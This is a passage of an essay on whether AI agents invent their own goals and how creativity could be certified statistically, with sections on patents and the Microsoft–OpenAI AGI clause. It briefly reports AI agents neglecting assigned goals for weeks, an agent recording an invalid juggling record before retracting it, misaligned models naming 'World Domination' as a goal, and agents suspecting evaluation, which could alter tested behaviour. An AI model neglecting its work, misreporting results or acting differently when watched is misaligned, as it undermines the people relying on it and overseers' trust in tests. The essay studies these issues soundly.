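Agents with internet access have had similar freedom in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and each control a computer. The organisers usually assign goals but sometimes let the agents choose. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer art, while o3 struggled to build a bot that fetched NASA's astronomy picture of the day. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that in February 2026 agents expanded a log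 of the Village's history from 276 to 487 events in two days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both accounts, which may contain errors. Most of these projects are what one would expect from models trained to write code and documents.

### Research questions that AI systems choose

In one of Szeider's runs, o3 decided to study ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with a chemical called a pheromone, and programmers imitate this to find short paths through networks. The agent proposed adding a negative pheromone to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea, but it could not run the program.

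The agent chose its own research question, since nobody had asked it about ants. Its idea was not historically new, because James Montgomery and Marcus Randall had published on "anti-pheromone" in 2002. In Boden's terms, it could be at most P-creative, meaning new to the agent itself, and only if the model was not recalling their work or something similar.

On the island, one question came more directly from the agent's own experience. The agent noticed that a block flew unusually far when thrown during a jump, and suggested that thrown objects inherit the thrower's speed. It predicted that a throw made while falling would therefore be shorter, and its test confirmed this. Six of the 13 agents discovered the jumping throw, which the island's designers had not known was possible. But agents also drew wrong conclusions, such as attributing the ring's long flight to aerodynamics, which the island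 does not have.

A system can produce a question worth answering without having the goal of answering it. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures about networks of points and lines. It could discard a conjecture that failed on a known example, but it didn't try to prove the rest. Mathematicians including Erdős adopted some of the conjectures as goals and worked on them.

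### Three conditions for goal invention

To show that a system invented a goal, an examiner would need evidence of three things:

- **Absence:** the goal was not in the prompt or the training data.
- **Cost:** the system gave up time, resources or progress on something else to pursue it.
- **Point:** reaching the goal would achieve something that makes sense of the effort.

The absence criterion rules out copying and following instructions, including the goal inference that ARC-AGI-3 tests. The cost criterion rules out goals that a system only writes down, and the point criterion rules out malfunctions.

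One agent on the island, for example, recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon" with a cube. It later checked the timings and found they were too short for real catches, because it had been picking the cube up again before it could fly. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

The prompt did not mention juggling or records, and the island did not exist when the model was trained. But the training data surely contain jugglers, records and people who withdraw a flawed result. So the exact goal of 50 genuine catches of that cube on that island was new, but the general idea of setting an honest record was not. As with any claim of novelty, an examiner has to state the level of detail at which the goal is judged new. Requiring every ingredient to be new would be too strict, since the neighbour who bred a tomato for shade had presumably heard of plant breeding.

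The evidence that the agent sacrificed anything for its goal is weaker. It gave up a record and spent time replacing it, but it had no other task, so it may have lost nothing by spending that time. An examiner could limit the number of moves the agent can make, or assign it another task and see whether it still returned to juggling.

The goal does have a point. A juggling record in which the cube never flies is worthless as juggling, so it made sense to try again. The new record is useless outside the game, but so are most human sporting records. The episode is modest evidence that the agent invented a small goal.

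An agent can also depart from its instructions, and seriously harm its assigned work, without inventing a new goal. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that GPT-5 and o3 neglected their assigned goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. The spreadsheets had no evident purpose and are common in office work, so a habit from training seems a likelier explanation than a new goal. Similarly, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a key could distract an agent in a simple grid world even when there was no door to open. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

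Asking a system about its goals is of limited help in detecting them. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had acquired harmful tendencies in training gave answers such as "World Domination" when asked what they would pursue if nobody controlled them. Their descriptions of themselves changed with further training. Such answers may reveal something about a model's tendencies, but they do not show that it is pursuing the goal it names.

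Models can also be wrong about what they will do next. One of Szeider's Gemini agents predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. A goal is better evidence when the system states it beforehand and the log records sustained work towards it, as with the agent that hopped round its monument.

### Training, evolution and upbringing

Sceptics may object that a machine's goals are never its own, because they all trace back to the objective that developers used in training. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did. Nachkov and colleagues say there is "no absolute open-endedness", because an agent's design and prompt always constrain the goals it sets.

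One reply is that human goals also have outside origins, in evolution and upbringing. If such an origin disqualified a goal, no person would have invented one either. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and parents and teachers shaped what we value, yet we still say that a woman who takes up the cello at sixty chose to do so. Colas and colleagues note that although human exploration came from a process that maximised reproduction, it does not aim at any specific later task.

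This answers the general objection, but it does not show that machine goals are as independent as ours. *Artificial Id* (2026) points out that organisms get no objective, success check or stopping rule from nature, only changing conditions for survival. Current agents get much of their direction from the harness. Developers can also train a model specifically to propose projects that people find interesting, whereas evolution did not select humans specifically for playing the cello. The useful question is therefore how much of a particular goal the training had already fixed.

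An examiner can partly test whether a goal is a system's own. If every copy of a model forms the same goal wherever it is, training probably fixed that goal. Differences between copies don't prove that training didn't fix their goals, because random word choices can also cause them. A goal that depends on what has happened to the agent is stronger evidence. One agent on the island accidentally threw the ring into the sea, then built a heart out of blocks as a memorial to it. Memorials are a familiar human idea, but the agent would have had no reason to build this one if it had not lost the ring.

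Cloos and colleagues used a method that could test such stories experimentally. They deleted every mention of one technique for producing extra blocks from an agent's notes. The average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, while its scores on three other tasks did not change significantly. An examiner could delete the record of the event that seems to have prompted a goal, run several copies of the system with and without that record, and see whether the goal still appears.

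### Presence and absence of new goals

One clear case is enough to show that a system has formed a new goal, but no finite record can prove that it will never form one. Tekofsky calls the AI Village an "existence proof, not a controlled experiment". The Village shows that agents can behave in certain ways, but not how often they do or that they will not behave in others.

People want AI systems certified for opposite reasons. A laboratory may want a system that finds its own research questions, while a bank may want assurance that its software will pursue only the goals it is given. One good example of a system finding its own question would partly satisfy the laboratory, but the bank needs a claim that covers every future run.

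The bank can at least put an upper limit on how often the system invents goals. If an examiner watches 300 independent runs and sees none, she can be 95 per cent confident that invented goals occur in fewer than 1 per cent of such runs. A bank that runs the system a million times a year could still see them in nearly 10,000 runs.

Even that limit holds only if the examiner would recognise a new goal, which is uncertain when one action can serve several goals. It also depends on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025, agents in the Village more often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation. If that assumption changes what they do, even a very long test may be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

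## What a certificate of creativity could claim

The bank's limit of 1 per cent comes from a calculation that works equally well for creative tasks. Suppose a system fails at a proportion q of the tasks on a list. If an examiner draws N of them at random, the chance that the system succeeds at all of them is (1 − q)^N. With a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 tasks, that chance is 4.9 per cent. An examiner who sees no failures in 300 tasks can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate on the listed tasks is below about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent means that this method would pass a system with a higher failure rate less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the limit, which also depends on what we knew about the system beforehand.

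In general, N successes without a failure put the failure rate below

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is close to 3/N. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns against the more familiar error bars, which shrink to nothing when a model gets everything right. They would give "100 per cent, plus or minus zero" after ten tasks as readily as after 300. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the correct formula to tests for harmful outputs. A limit of 1 per cent takes 299 clean results, and a limit of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995, more than any of the eight test suites in the review contains.

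*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the formula to audit detectors of AI-written text, requires that the examiner fix N before seeing any results and that the test items be independent. If a company tested a system with a 1 per cent failure rate twenty times, on 300 new tasks each time, it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one perfect run that it could advertise. If the 300 tasks were ten rewordings of each of 30 originals, they might provide little more evidence than 30 tasks, for which the limit is 9.5 per cent.

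Even a properly conducted test covers only the list from which the tasks came. Suppose the list consists of mathematics problems, 0.5 per cent of them in geometry, and the system fails every geometry problem but solves all the others. It has a 22 per cent chance of a perfect run, and the certificate would be true, since the system's failure rate of 0.5 per cent is below 1 per cent. But a geometer who bought the system would see it fail on every geometry problem. A composer would learn nothing from the certificate, because the list contained no music and the formula doesn't measure how similar different kinds of task are. This is a severe limit for creative work, because nobody has a list of all creative tasks.

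Few systems will succeed at every creative task, so a certificate would more often state a minimum success rate. If a system succeeds at 40 of 100 randomly drawn tasks, the examiner can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is above 31 per cent. A system with a true rate of 31 per cent would do at least that well less than 4 per cent of the time.

### Estimating the number of unseen ideas

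Someone who buys ideas in bulk may also want to know how soon the system will start repeating itself. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch 100, mark them, put them back and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 500. Likewise, if a system produces two batches of 100 distinct ideas with 20 in common, the estimate is

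100 × 100 / 20 = 500.

Chance alone makes this a rough figure. If the system really had 500 equally likely ideas, two batches would usually share between 13 and 27 ideas, which gives estimates from 770 down to 370.

The method assumes that both batches come from the same fixed stock, that the first does not affect the second, that every idea is equally likely, and that someone can tell when two ideas are the same. If a system favours some ideas over others, the estimate will be too low. Suppose it puts the same 20 ideas into every batch and picks the other 80 at random from 8,000 rarer ones. Two batches would share about 21 ideas, giving an estimate of about 480 when the true stock is 8,020. If a system remembers the first batch and avoids repeating it, the estimate will be too high.

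Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, applied a version of this method to GPT-4. They had it write about 1,200 ideas in one session for products that college students might buy for under $50, and counted an idea as a repeat if its cosine similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.8. If a system draws N ideas from T equally likely ones, the number of different ideas should be about

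U = T(1 − e^(−N/T)),

so anyone who knows N and U can work out T. With a plain prompt, 13.8 per cent of the ideas were repeats and the estimate was about 3,700. When the prompt told the model to draft a list of titles and then make them bolder and more different, repeats fell to 11.7 per cent and the estimate rose to 4,700.

At least two of the assumptions fail here. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from across the team's prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper came up 30 times. If 3,700 ideas were equally likely, it would come up less than once on average. Uneven repetition like this makes the estimate too low. But the model also had its earlier ideas in context as it wrote, which probably reduced repetition and made the estimate too high. We can't easily tell which error is larger, so the figures are more useful for comparing prompts than for counting the ideas GPT-4 could generate.

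Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, avoided both problems. They asked each of nine models 1,000 separate times to name a possible application of language models, and used a method that allows for favourites. Its simplest form predicts the number of new ideas in another batch of the same size as

n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + ...,

where n₁ is the number of ideas that appeared once, n₂ the number that appeared twice, and so on. If 300 ideas appeared once, 100 twice, 40 three times and 10 four times, a second batch should contain about 230 new ones. Ideas that appeared only once count for most because they nearly escaped notice, so many similar ones probably did.

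Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696 distinct answers, and the estimated total was 3,013. DeepSeek-V3 gave 17, with an estimated total of 48. These totals predict what 100 further batches would add, a long extrapolation. *Estimating the number of unseen species* describes the simple formula as nearly unbiased for up to one further batch. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version that is more stable over longer ranges. It worked well in their tests on lists of theorems, but only for up to three further batches. The count also depends on the question. Claude gave 133 distinct answers when asked for dream jobs instead of applications.

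A system that never repeats itself is harder still to measure. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, give another estimate of the total,

S = kn / (n − f),

where n is the number of answers, k the number of distinct ones and f the number that appeared once. Ten answers with six distinct meanings, four of which appeared once, give an estimate of ten. If all ten answers differ, the formula divides by zero. The examiner then knows only that the stock is probably large compared with the sample.

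The ideas in a large stock may not be good or new to the world. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that GPT-4's product ideas were seven times as likely as students' ideas to rank in the top tenth by customers' intention to buy, but were much more alike. A large stock can also leave gaps. As they increased a pool of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest machine idea kept falling, from 0.546 to 0.478. But for the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

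### How certificates expire and mislead

A certificate describes a system as it was on the day of the test, and a newer version may be worse. Terwiesch and colleagues took 100 product ideas from each of several models and measured their diversity as the average distance between ideas. The students' ideas scored 0.773. The table shows four models that OpenAI released over two years.

| Model | Released | Diversity of ideas |
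|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

A certificate based on GPT-4 Turbo would have overstated the diversity of both later models. Many of o3-mini's ideas were desk organisers.

The harness can matter as much as the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so a certificate has to name the whole set-up. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it wrote its ideas in long lists, but only 0.452 when each idea came from a fresh session, because it could not see what it had already suggested. A certificate also must not count results from a related system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

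Because of contamination, an examiner needs new tasks to renew a certificate. The reference set also goes out of date. If a product idea that was new in January is in the shops by June, a system that suggests it again in July has produced nothing new, even if the system hasn't changed.

An examiner may also fail to draw out what the system can do. Li and colleagues got more theorems out of models by giving clearer instructions, asking for more answers at a time and raising the temperature. Terwiesch and colleagues raised GPT-4o's diversity from 0.679 to 0.757 by giving it random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. But when they twice told it to make each idea bolder, diversity fell to 0.575 because it added scents to many of the products.

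Poor prompting during testing is less likely to invalidate a claimed minimum than a claimed maximum. If a system succeeds at 31 per cent of tasks with a mediocre prompt, it can still do at least that well after somebody finds a better one. But the bank's claim that a system invents goals in fewer than 1 per cent of runs may prove false if somebody finds a prompt that makes it invent them more often.

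### Patent offices

Patent offices already certify that inventions are new, non-obvious and useful. In the United States, the applicant writes claims that list the invention's essential parts. An examiner compares those claims with what was public before the filing date, with some exceptions for the inventor's own disclosures.

One student in the product study proposed a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds away for walking. The shoe would fail the novelty test if a single earlier document described every part of it. If one document described the shoe and another described a suitable hinge, the examiner would ask whether combining them would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in shoemaking. To pass the utility test, the shoe needs a specific and credible use, but nobody has to want to buy it.

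Anyone who certifies AI could borrow much from this procedure. The filing date fixes the reference set, the claims fix the level of detail, and a competitor who later finds an earlier shoe can challenge the patent.

A patent certifies an invention, not the inventor's ability. Someone who stumbles on one good hinge gets the same kind of patent as someone who will design twenty more. Under American law, examiners must disregard how the inventor arrived at the idea. The Supreme Court wrote in 1941 that an invention must reveal a "flash of creative genius", but Congress rejected that approach in 1952. A patent on a design produced by an AI system would therefore be evidence of one creative product. To judge the system's ability, a buyer would still need a sample of its other attempts, including the failures.

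### The Microsoft and OpenAI panel

Microsoft and OpenAI planned to have experts judge whether a system had general intelligence, which is a different ability from creativity. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what test they would use.

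In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) recounts earlier attempts to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement instead required systems that could earn the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to assess than intelligence, but a popular product might earn that much without being generally intelligent.

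In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed, but they amended the agreement two months later. According to Microsoft (2026), the payments now run until 2030, are subject to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The April announcement mentions neither the panel nor the research rights. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI. The arrangement seems to have lasted six months without producing a public verdict.

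In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Under the October terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, but without published criteria, outsiders would have had little way to check the panel's answer.

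### A certificate for an invented system

A defensible certificate would be as precise as a patent about dates and earlier work, but it would also state how often the system succeeds. The example below is for Kiln-3, an imaginary AI system that designs pottery glazes.

| What the certificate states | Entry for Kiln-3 |
|---|---|
| System | The model version of 1 October 2026, with its standard prompt and chemistry software |
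| Field | Stoneware glazes that meet a potter's written brief, tested on 100 briefs drawn at random from 2,400 that potters sent to a supplier in October 2026 |
| Reference set and date | 30,000 recipes in public databases and books on 1 November 2026 |
| Resources | One recipe per brief, an hour of computing, no web access and no human help |
| Judges | Three potters who do not know who designed the glaze, at least two of whom must agree that the fired tile meets the brief |
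| Claim and error rate | New and suitable glazes for at least 27 per cent of such briefs, with 90 per cent confidence |
| Expiry | 1 November 2027, or any earlier change to the model, prompt or software |

Kiln-3 succeeded on 40 of the 100 briefs, which gives a minimum success rate of 31 per cent. The certificate claims only 27 per cent because the search for earlier recipes may miss some. Potters can make much the same glaze from different minerals, so the examiners compare the oxides that remain after firing rather than the ingredients. To test the search, they rewrite 60 published recipes with other minerals, and it recognises all 60. It therefore misses fewer than 5 per cent of old glazes like these, by the formula for a perfect run.

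In the worst case, 5 per cent of the glazes that should have failed were wrongly counted as new. If t is the true success rate, then t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.31, so t is about 27 per cent. The minimum success rate and the limit on missed recipes each have a 5 per cent risk of being wrong, so the risk that at least one is wrong is no more than 10 per cent.

The certificate does not cover goal-setting, because potters supplied every brief. It also judges usefulness by the judges' verdict, so buyers with different tastes may be disappointed. But a studio with ten briefs of the same kind could use it to estimate the chance that Kiln-3 will produce at least one new and suitable glaze, which is about 96 per cent if the minimum success rate is right and the results are independent. A studio that works in porcelain would need a separate test.
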